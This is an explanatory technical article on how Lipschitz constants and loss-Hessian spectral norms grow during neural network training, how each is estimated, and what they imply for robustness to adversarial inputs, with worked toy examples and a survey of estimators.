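# Growth of Lipschitz constants and Hessian norms during neural network training, and what it says about robustness

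## What Lipschitz constants and Hessian norms measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as one score for each of ten kinds of object. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs on a set of training examples are from the desired ones. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

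A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input, with the weights held fixed. The spectral norm of the loss Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, with the data held fixed. Both usually rise during training, and researchers have read these increases as signs that the network is becoming more complex and more fragile.

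### Sensitivity to the input

Write f for the network with its weights fixed. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v, where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. If L is 5, a change of 0.1 in the input cannot move the output by more than 0.5. This is a worst case. A single pair of inputs anywhere in the space can set the value, and the network may be much calmer everywhere else.

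The Lipschitz constant can also be calculated from derivatives. The input Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, is the steepest rate of change at one input. The largest Jacobian norm over all inputs equals the Lipschitz constant, provided that the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the set of inputs (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Many networks use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It has no ordinary derivative at zero, so a generalised derivative is used there.

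A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to a small neighbourhood of one input. For some architectures, only the local constant is finite. In standard self-attention, which transformers use to relate parts of the input to one another, the rate of change grows with the size of the input, so no finite L covers every input. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses a compromise between the local and global versions, an "effective" constant taken over the region in and around the data.

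Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so published values are nearly always estimates. The product bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which gives an upper bound. The sampled lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a finite set of inputs.

The practical concern is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given type and size of attack, so the figure means little unless both are reported. It measures decisions, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures how fast scores can change. The margin, which is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up, connects the two. If the margin at an input is m and changes at a rate of at most K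 nearby, then no change to the input smaller than m/K, within that neighbourhood, can make the two scores equal. Doubling every score doubles m, K and the Lipschitz constant but leaves m/K and every decision unchanged.

### Curvature in the weights

The loss Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, and they are positive where the loss curves upward and negative where it curves downward. The Hessian spectral norm is the largest absolute value among these eigenvalues. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue with its sign kept. The two measures differ only when the eigenvalue largest in absolute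 value is negative, which is unusual late in training.

At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance ε in the worst possible direction raises the loss by about ½ · (spectral norm of the Hessian) · ε². *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this approximation to relate the Hessian to another definition of sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the minimum. Others have used the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) or the volume of the surrounding low-loss region. Results for one of these measures may not hold for another. The input Hessian is a separate matrix, containing second derivatives with respect to the inputs rather than the weights.

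In optimisation, "Lipschitz constant" often describes the gradient of the loss. Textbooks call a loss "L-smooth" when its gradient never changes by more than L times the change in the weights. This L is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and over a convex region of weight space it equals the largest Hessian spectral norm in the region. This matters in optimisation because gradient descent lowers the loss at every step as long as the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the sharpness, a classical guarantee that *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) restates. An optimisation paper that assumes a small Lipschitz constant may therefore be assuming gentle curvature in the weights, which implies nothing about how the network responds to an altered input. Without further qualification, "Lipschitz constant" properly refers to the network as a function of its inputs.

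### Why both count as complexity measures

A model counts as complex, roughly, when it could have fitted many different data sets, meaningless ones included. Good results on the training data then give little reason to expect good results on new data. Lipschitz constants enter this argument through generalisation bounds, theorems that cap the error on new data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an influential one. Choose any margin γ. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the share of training examples whose margin falls short of γ, plus terms that shrink as the number of examples n grows. The important one is proportional, up to logarithms, to

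‖X‖ · R / (γ · n).

Here ‖X‖ is the overall size of the training inputs, and R is the product bound times a correction for how the weights are spread within each layer, so a bigger product weakens the guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues call the product the Lipschitz constant, but it is an upper bound on that constant.

Bartlett and colleagues also measured the product of layer norms during training. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The gap between test error and training error rose and fell with the product, but the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. When they divided the product by the margin, the growth across epochs disappeared, because the margins were growing too. So even in the work that did most to establish the product of norms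 as a complexity measure, a rise in the product during training did not by itself mean a rise in complexity.

The division also matters for the theory, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls it critical to a valid bound. Without it, multiplying the last layer by 100 would inflate the margins without changing any prediction.

Curvature is also linked to complexity through description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Rounding a network's weights coarsely at a flat minimum therefore increases the error little, while a sharp minimum requires more precise weights and so more bits to describe them. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe, so the network at the flat minimum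 is simpler and should do better on new data.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm to search for flat minima and compared it with ordinary training on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27 per cent error. Over ten paired runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and their algorithm ended at most 0.25 points above it. The network had 20 hidden units, of which the algorithm left one in use. This is old evidence from a tiny system, and the algorithm sought a large box of acceptable weights rather than a small top eigenvalue. The two targets are still partly related. For a fixed tolerance for extra loss, the distance a weight can move is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so if the curvature along some direction rises fourfold, the weights need one more bit of precision in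 that direction. The spectral norm reflects this only for the single steepest direction.

### A network with two weights

Both measures can be computed by hand for a network with one input, one output and two weights applied in sequence, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. Its only training example has input 1 and target output 2, and its loss is ½(f(1) − 2)² = ½(w₁w₂ − 2)².

The input Jacobian is w₁w₂ at every input, so the Lipschitz constant is |w₁w₂|, and the product bound is exact here. The Hessian of the loss is a 2 × 2 matrix with w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 2 in both off-diagonal entries. At (w₁, w₂) = (0.5, 0.5), the diagonal entries are both 0.25 and the off-diagonal entries are both −1.5, so the eigenvalues are 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 and 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. At (√2, √2), all four entries are 2, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.

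| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Function | Loss | Lipschitz constant | Hessian eigenvalues | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25x | 1.53 | 0.25 | 1.75, −1.25 | 1.75 |
| (1, 1) | x | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (√2, √2) | 2x | 0 | 2 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| (4, 0.5) | 2x | 0 | 2 | 16.25, 0 | 16.25 |

The first three rows lie on an actual training path. When the two weights are equal, their gradients are equal, so gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5) with a small learning rate increases both together until they reach √2. The Lipschitz constant rises throughout, from 0.25 to 2. It has to reach 2 because any function of this form that returns 2 for the input 1 has a slope of at least 2. The Hessian norm also ends higher, though it dips to 1 halfway. Cohen and colleagues also saw a brief early dip in sharpness in a network trained on 5,000 photographs.

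The other L, the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient, depends on the region of weight space considered. It is 4 when both weights lie between 0.5 and √2, and 46 when they can range up to 4. Over the whole plane, no finite L exists.

In the last row, at (4, 0.5), the network computes 2x, just as it does at (√2, √2). Its predictions, Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy under any attack on the input are therefore the same, but its Hessian norm is four times as large. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 0.08 instead of 0.02. By the rule of one bit per fourfold rise in the Hessian norm, the steepest direction needs about one more bit of precision to describe the same function.

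### The same function at any curvature

The two-weight example generalizes to ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling shrinks the first layer's block of the Hessian by α², grows the second layer's block by α², and leaves the cross terms unchanged. The step from (√2, √2) to (4, 0.5) is the case α = 2√2. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that rescaling can make the spectral norm arbitrarily large starting from any minimum with a non-zero Hessian. Volume has the same problem as a measure, because the same rescaling puts every minimum in a low-loss region of infinite volume.

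*Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) applied this rescaling to a two-layer ReLU network, which changed the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the network's predictions. The rescaling does not change the product bound, because α and 1/α cancel.

For a product of two factors like the one above, *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) shows that the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is the sum of the squared weights, here w₁² + w₂². This sum is at least 2|w₁w₂|, so a small Hessian norm at a minimum guarantees a small Lipschitz constant in the toy network, but a large Hessian norm is compatible with any Lipschitz constant. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) proposes a looser relationship for deep networks, in which sharpness and the input Jacobian tend to rise and fall together "under certain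 conditions". The relationship is conditional partly because the first layer's Jacobian does not appear in the main part of the Hessian.

Depth also changes the scale of the Hessian norm. In a chain of weights all equal to 1, with a target of 1 and the same half-squared loss, the function is f(x) = x at any length, but the sharpness equals the number of weights. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses such a chain to show why even the flattest available minimum gets sharper with depth. The Hessian norms of a 10-layer and a 50-layer network are therefore not on the same scale.

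*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), though critical of flatness, points out that rescaling a network's weights changes its gradients as well as its Hessian, so the rescaling argument, taken at full strength, would also count against gradient descent. That is a fair point, and the Hessian norm does matter for training because it governs which learning rates are stable. But the norm depends on how the network's function is parameterized, whereas robustness to altered inputs depends only on the function itself.

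With very small steps, the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training, so training preserves any imbalance in the initial weights. A balanced start therefore does not lead the toy network to lopsided weights like (4, 0.5), but a start at about (3.97, 0.1) does. Along that path the Lipschitz constant rises fivefold, from 0.4 to 2, while the Hessian norm hardly changes, from 15.9 to 16.25. Larger steps shrink the imbalance somewhat, an effect that *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) studies in chains of scalar weights.

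The issue also arises in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to adapt large models. LoRA stores the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, so one can be scaled up and the other down without changing the product. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) removes this freedom by keeping the two factors balanced, to speed up convergence.

Another response is to replace the spectral norm with a measure that rescaling does not change. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a change of coordinates can give the Hessian trace any value while keeping all eigenvalues in the same proportions, and it proposes measuring the shape of the spectrum instead. Uniform rescaling leaves this shape unchanged, but layer-by-layer rescaling multiplies different blocks of the Hessian by different factors, which generally changes it.

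### What sequential training can mean

Claims that these quantities grow "over sequential training" cover three situations. In the simplest, the network makes repeated passes, called epochs, over the same data with the same loss. Khromov and Singh, and Bartlett and colleagues, tracked their Lipschitz bounds in this setting. In continual learning, the network moves to new tasks, such as from recognising digits to recognising clothing, and starts each with the weights from the previous task. Researchers there also watch for loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn new tasks after many earlier ones. Finally, training can have stages with different purposes. For example, a language model first learns to predict general text and is then fine-tuned on a narrower set of examples. The data change at each stage, and often the loss does too.

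When training continues on the same task, any change in the Lipschitz constant or the Hessian norm comes from the weights, provided both are measured on the same examples throughout. When the task or training stage changes, the Hessian can change before any weight does, because it also depends on the loss and the data. In the toy network at (√2, √2), changing the target from 2 to 3 immediately lowers the Hessian norm from 4 to 3, and training on the new target then raises it to 6. The Lipschitz constant stays at 2 when the target changes and rises to 3 with retraining. A real network's global Lipschitz constant also stays fixed until the weights change, but a sampled lower bound on it can change as soon as the task does, because a new task usually supplies new inputs at which to measure the Jacobian.

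## How Lipschitz constants are estimated

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, at a given input. The input Jacobian of a two-layer network is therefore W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. Fifty hidden units allow 2⁵⁰ such patterns, about 10¹⁵, and the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst one that some input can produce. Luo and colleagues cite a proof that the constant is also "inapproximable" in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis,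 a standard conjecture about how slow algorithms for such search problems must be.

Practical methods therefore give up either exactness or scale. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

| Method | Needs besides the weights | Gives | Holds over | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | nothing | upper bound | all inputs | every layer must have a finite constant |
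| Layer pairs (SeqLip) | nothing | upper bound | all inputs | exhaustive search up to about 20 units per layer |
| Largest sampled Jacobian norm | a set of inputs | lower bound | any region containing those inputs | ImageNet models, on a subset of the images |
| Extreme-value fit (CLEVER) | one input and a radius | estimate | a ball around the input | one fit per input |
| Local bound propagation (Fast-Lip) | one input and a radius | upper bound | a ball around the input | loosens as the ball grows |
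| Semidefinite program (LipSDP) | nothing | upper bound | all inputs | small networks |
| Integer program (LipMIP) | a region | exact value | that region | very small networks |

### The product of layer norms

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which equals the largest singular value σ₁. Power iteration estimates σ₁ without decomposing the matrix. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases the share of the vector that lies along the direction W stretches most, so the vector turns towards that direction and its length after multiplication by W approaches σ₁.

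Luo and colleagues state that the error after T rounds is proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value. Fifty rounds shrink the error about 200-fold if the ratio is 0.9, but by only 40 per cent if it is 0.99. The estimate approaches σ₁ from below, so a product of norms computed with too few rounds can be slightly too small to be a true upper bound.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, are also linear, but the equivalent matrix W can be enormous. Scaman and Virmaux run power iteration without writing W out. For a layer f, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² with respect to x is WᵀWx, which is one round of power iteration, and any deep-learning library can compute it automatically.

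The remaining layers have known constants. ReLU and max pooling have constant 1. The sigmoid has constant 1/4, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has constant 1/2. Luo and colleagues corrected earlier papers that had put both at 1. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so each GELU layer increases the product by about 13 per cent. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of some function g, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of g. Sixteen such blocks give a product of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 even if every g has constant 1.

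Multiplying these numbers gives the product bound. The calculation needs no data and takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training, but the bound can be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, with weight matrices W₁ = diag(3, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3), where diag(a, b) scales the two coordinates by a and b. Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 9. But the first layer triples the first coordinate and the second layer divides it by ten, while the second coordinate is divided by ten and then tripled. When both units are on, the Jacobian is diag(0.3, 0.3), and switching a unit off only replaces one of these entries with zero. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.3, one thirtieth of the bound.

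Multiplying the layers' norms amounts to assuming that the direction each layer stretches most, after passing through the ReLU, is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much this overestimates the Lipschitz constant in an idealised case where each layer has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers are random and independent. In the limit of wide layers, each activation layer lowers the constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five linear layers, the total factor is π⁴, or roughly 100. Trained layers are not independent and usually have several large singular values, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the best improvement one could hope for.

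Their SeqLip method recovers some of the lost precision. It splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers, finds the worst on/off pattern for each pair separately, and multiplies the results. The example above has only one pair, so SeqLip returns the exact answer, 0.3. It can try every pattern when layers have at most about 20 units. For wider layers it uses gradient ascent, which came within 1 per cent of the worst pattern's value wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check. Gradient ascent can miss the worst pattern and give a number that is too low, so the result for wide layers is not a guaranteed upper bound.

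### Sampling the Jacobian

The sampled lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a finite set of inputs. It can be far below the Lipschitz constant if those inputs miss the regions where the network's output changes fastest. In the diagonal example, if both coordinates of every sampled input are negative, both units are off and the lower bound is zero.

Dividing the change in output between two inputs by the distance between them also gives a lower bound. Khromov and Singh tried both methods on a small fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. At one late checkpoint, the Jacobian method gave 19.4 and the pairwise method gave 8.8. Both are lower bounds, so the higher value is closer to the true constant. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

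The estimate depends on which stage of the network's output one differentiates. Khromov and Singh found that applying softmax to the scores of a network trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, greatly reduced the sampled constant. Published values are comparable only if they refer to the same stage.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For a network that takes 224 × 224 colour images, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that measuring the lower bound on all of ImageNet at a single checkpoint takes almost as much computation as training ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. This may be an underestimate, because computing the Jacobians one row at a time takes 1.2 billion backward passes on single images, whereas their reference training run,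 with 106,000 gradient steps on batches of 1,024, takes about 109 million.

Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images, and they measured how much using a subset lowers the estimate on ResNet18, a smaller related network. Across 1,000 random subsets of 200,000 images, the lower bound averaged 249, with a standard deviation of 21. That average is 10.5 per cent below the value for the full training set. With 50,000 images the shortfall was 20.9 per cent. The bound is a maximum over images, so it depends on the most extreme image in the subset. Drawing new images at every checkpoint would add swings of 8 or 9 per cent unrelated to training, which they avoided by keeping the same subset throughout.

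### How close the two bounds come to the truth

To see where the true Lipschitz constant lies between the bounds, Khromov and Singh built a problem small enough to search. They drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters in a square and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the 45 points was 135.8, which is 6 per cent below the 144.2 found by a dense search over one million points in the square. Searching a square twice as wide also gave 144.2. The product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times the dense-search value.

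The function was steepest at the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to them. Khromov and Singh think this is why sampling works in general. A classifier's prediction has to change somewhere between examples with different labels, and adversarial examples are evidence that the boundary is usually close to the data.

The researchers also searched for inputs at which the networks were steeper. For the small fully connected network, they enlarged the sample from 4,000 training points to about a million by adding test points and mixtures of pairs of points. The resulting estimate stayed much closer to the original lower bound than to the product upper bound. For ResNet18, averaging pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms shifted the distribution of norms upwards by less than a factor of two. For six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10,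 measuring at adversarially perturbed images rather than the original images changed the lower bound by between −6 and +4.5 per cent.

These shifts are small compared with the gap between the two bounds, which is about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the product, at least for inputs that resemble the data.

None of these searches directly maximizes the Jacobian norm. The adversarial perturbations increase the loss instead, and they lowered the measured constant in three of the six networks. Luo and colleagues describe gradient ascent on the gradient norm itself, but this requires a function with second derivatives. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant on each region where the network is linear, so the gradient of its norm is zero almost everywhere and gradient ascent makes no progress. The samples and their mixtures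 also cover very little of the 150,528-dimensional input space. The checks support the sampled bound as a measure of steepness near the data, but the network could be steeper elsewhere.

### Estimates and bounds around one input

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses random samples to estimate the true maximum gradient norm near an input. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method draws random points from a small ball around the input and computes, at each point, the gradient norm of the difference between two class scores. The largest norm varies from one set of draws to the next. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, suitably rescaled maxima of many independent draws can approach only three families of distribution, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper endpoint. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the observed maxima and takes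 its upper endpoint as the local Lipschitz constant. It then divides the margin by this constant to score robustness without running an attack.

The result is an estimate and is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a function of one variable is flat except for a single jump of height 1 spread over a width of one millionth. Its steepest slope is a million, but the chance that any of 1,000 random points in an interval of length 1 around the jump lands on it is about one in a thousand. If they all miss, every sampled gradient is zero, so the fitted maximum is zero and the function looks perfectly robust. A network that rounds its input pixel values has the same problem everywhere, because its gradient is zero between sudden steps. The theory also fits ReLU networks imperfectly, because their gradient norms take only finitely many values in a ball, while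 the Weibull curve is smooth.

Local bound propagation avoids these failures because it covers every point in the ball. Fast-Lip first computes, layer by layer, the range of inputs each ReLU unit can receive when the network's input is in the ball. Units with entirely positive ranges are always on, those with entirely negative ranges are always off, and the rest are undecided. In a two-layer network, each entry of the gradient is a sum of one product of weights for each unit that is on. The always-on units contribute a fixed amount. Adding only the positive products from the undecided units gives the entry's largest possible value, and adding only the negative ones gives its smallest. The larger of these two in absolute value bounds the entry's magnitude, and combining the bounds for all entries gives a bound on the gradient's norm.

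This is an upper bound, often far tighter than a global one when most units are decided. It can still be loose because it treats undecided units as if they could switch independently. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but near x = 0 both units are undecided, with products +1 and −1, so the method returns 1 instead of 0. A larger ball leaves more units undecided and makes such errors more common. The calculation also applies to only one input at one radius, so following a network through training means repeating it for many inputs at every checkpoint.

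### Tighter bounds for small networks

LipSDP computes a bound that holds for all inputs and accounts for how the layers interact. It uses the fact that when the input to a ReLU activation changes, the output changes in the same direction and by at most the same amount.

The diagonal example shows how that helps. Along one coordinate, let a be the weight into the unit and b the weight out of it. If the input changes by Δx and the unit's output by Δz, the fact about ReLU means that Δz(aΔx − Δz) is never negative. The aim is to find the smallest t for which (bΔz)² ≤ tΔx² always holds. Adding a non-negative multiple of the first expression to the left-hand side can only make the inequality harder to satisfy, so it is enough to find a multiplier λ ≥ 0 with

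(bΔz)² + 2λΔz(aΔx − Δz) ≤ tΔx²

for every Δx and Δz, whether or not a ReLU could produce them. This holds exactly when 2λ > b² and t(2λ − b²) ≥ a²λ² (for non-zero a and b). The smallest possible t is a²b², at λ = b². Both coordinates have |ab| = 0.3, so t = 0.09 and the Lipschitz bound is √t = 0.3, which is exact.

In a general network the coordinates interact, and the inequality becomes a condition on a large matrix, with one multiplier per hidden unit. Minimising t under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The matrix has one row and one column for every input and every hidden unit. For the ImageNet networks above, the inputs alone would require 150,528 rows, and storing one dense matrix of that size in double precision takes about 181 gigabytes. Khromov and Singh say they don't use tighter estimators because of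 their computational demands, which limit a study to small data sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10 at most.

The Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly for very small ReLU networks. The solver LipMIP, from *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), by Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis, does this with an integer program, in which some variables can take only whole values. Here those variables record which units are on. LipMIP's worst-case running time is still exponential, but its results can be used to check other methods. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks of increasing width on the same two-dimensional data. The exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the absolute error of the efficient estimators kept growing. In their comparisons, SeqLip overestimated the exact value by between 675 per cent and more than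 16,000 per cent. Some of that excess may come from a difference of norms, since SeqLip bounds the Euclidean length of the gradient and the comparison used its largest entry. The growing error is a bigger problem for tracking trends, because an efficient estimator's bound can rise steeply while the exact constant hardly changes.

### Attention and normalisation

Transformers have no product bound, because standard dot-product self-attention has no global constant. It replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements, and the weights depend on dot products between them. Consider a sequence of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with every learned weight set to 1. The first output is

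p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂,

where p comes from applying softmax to the products x₁·x₁ and x₁·x₂. At x₁ = 0 both products are zero and p is one half. A small change in x₁ then shifts p at a rate proportional to x₂, and shifting p moves the average by an amount also proportional to x₂. The rate of change of the first output with respect to x₁ works out at ½ + x₂²/4. It is 25.5 when x₂ is 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ is 100, and it has no limit.

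One of the bounds that Luo and colleagues collect applies to inputs within a ball around zero. It grows with the square of the ball's radius and, when the ball is large, with the square root of the sequence length. A 2025 refinement also uses the attention weights at the given input, which tightens the bound when the softmax is nearly saturated. Khromov and Singh reported only sampled lower bounds for their vision transformer.

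Transformers usually normalise the inputs to each attention layer, which keeps them bounded. But normalisation divides by the size of a signal, and dividing by a small number magnifies differences. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its size across a batch of examples, can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth. They considered a network with linear activations and orthogonal weight matrices. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths, so each has spectral norm 1 and the product of the norms is 1 at any depth. For every depth m, some choice of these weights gives a Lipschitz constant with respect to the input of at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on depth.

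The proof compares two batches, each arranged as a matrix with one row per example. In the first batch, one feature is a linear combination of the others, so the matrix is rank-deficient. The second batch differs from it by an exponentially small amount that breaks this dependence. Each normalisation step enlarges the difference a little, and after m layers the second batch has well-separated features while the first is still rank-deficient. The outputs are therefore a fixed distance apart, although the inputs were almost identical. Soleymani and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks and to the usual form of batch normalisation, which also subtracts the mean.

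The theorem covers the worst case, with weights chosen to produce it. It also treats a whole batch as the input, normalised by that batch's own statistics. Deployed image classifiers normally use statistics stored during training, so each batch-normalisation layer rescales every feature by a fixed factor. Khromov and Singh treat batch normalisation this way, and multiplying the weight norms by each layer's largest rescaling factor still gives a valid upper bound. The product of the weight norms alone is not a bound with either batch or stored statistics.

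Some evidence suggests that the mechanism also matters in trained networks. Soleymani and colleagues found on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 that noise that raised an image's rank reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more than equally strong noise confined to patterns already in the image.

### Values before training

Random networks give a baseline for any claim that training raises the Lipschitz constant. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) covers ReLU networks with a single output and random Gaussian weights, scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the length of a signal on average. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the constant is of order √d with high probability, whatever the width. The more common He initialisation scales the weights slightly differently, which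 makes the constant smaller by a factor of √d, so it is of order 1. Khromov and Singh's sampled value of 0.369 for an untrained network with one hidden layer is consistent with this, though the set-ups are not identical.

For deep random networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound of √d/4 on the Lipschitz constant, provided the layers are wide enough. Their upper bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with depth and very slowly with width. These bounds therefore don't determine whether the constant of an untrained network grows exponentially with depth.

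The product bound is very large even before training, so a large value late in training is not by itself evidence that training caused it. A square Gaussian matrix with this scaling can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2√2, even though the layer preserves length on average. Fifty such layers give a product of (2√2)⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10²². For an untrained ResNet50, Khromov and Singh measured a product on the order of 10²⁷.

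### Which estimator to trust for a trend

The product bound is off by a factor that changes during training, so it can exaggerate or understate growth in the Lipschitz constant, and there is no way to tell which from the product alone. Khromov and Singh fitted straight lines to the product and sampled bounds on logarithmic scales over the later part of training. For ResNet50, the slope was 7.32 for the product and 0.49 for the sampled bound. Between epochs 60 and 90, those slopes correspond to a roughly 19-fold rise in the product and a rise of about a fifth in the sampled bound. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the product had the smaller slope, 0.22 compared with 0.29 for the sampled bound.

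The product can also fail to reflect a change. When Khromov and Singh added the sampled bound to the loss as a penalty, test loss improved but the product barely changed.

The sampled lower bound is the better choice for tracking a network over time, if the inputs, the preprocessing and the stage at which the output is taken stay the same at every checkpoint. When a network is trained on a series of tasks, this requires one fixed set of inputs drawn from all of them. The average Jacobian norm is worth recording alongside the maximum, because a single unusual input can change the maximum. In the ResNet50 run, the two grew at nearly the same rate (0.48 and 0.49), so the rise was not confined to a few outliers. The average can't replace the maximum, though, because it may be far below the Lipschitz constant.

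A rising lower bound doesn't strictly prove that the constant over all inputs has risen, since the early samples may have missed an existing steep region. Proving it requires a later lower bound above an earlier upper bound. Khromov and Singh's small fully connected network meets this test because its two bounds began close together and the lower one then grew about sixtyfold. ResNet50 can't meet it because its upper bound started near 10²⁷. For networks of that size, the evidence of growth applies to inputs near the data, where most adversarial attacks also operate.

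## How the spectral norm of the Hessian is estimated

The loss Hessian H of a large network is too big to store. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, so its Hessian has about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill 2.5 petabytes in single precision. Finding every eigenvalue of a matrix with m rows also takes time proportional to m³. Researchers therefore choose a vector v with one entry per weight and compute the Hessian-vector product Hv directly, without ever forming H.

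### Products without the matrix

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and hold v fixed. The dot product g · v is a single number that depends on the weights, so a deep-learning library can differentiate it just as it differentiates a loss. The product rule gives

∇(g · v) = (∇g)v + (∇v)g = Hv,

because ∇g is the Hessian by definition and ∇v is zero. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) credits the trick to Pearlmutter, who published it in 1994. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software package for such measurements, put the cost at one gradient computation. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, put it at roughly two. On either count it grows with the number of weights and not with the square of that number.

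The two-weight network from earlier, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)², illustrates the trick. The gradient of the loss is g = (w₁w₂ − 2) · (w₂, w₁). For v = (1, 0), g · v is w₁w₂² − 2w₂. Differentiating this with respect to w₁ and w₂ gives (w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 2), which is the first column of the Hessian.

### Power iteration

Power iteration, used earlier for a layer's weight matrix, also works here, and it doesn't need the transpose because the Hessian is symmetric. Each round starts with a unit vector y and computes z = Hy with one Hessian-vector product. It records y · z, the curvature of the loss along y, as the current estimate, then rescales z to unit length for use as the next y.

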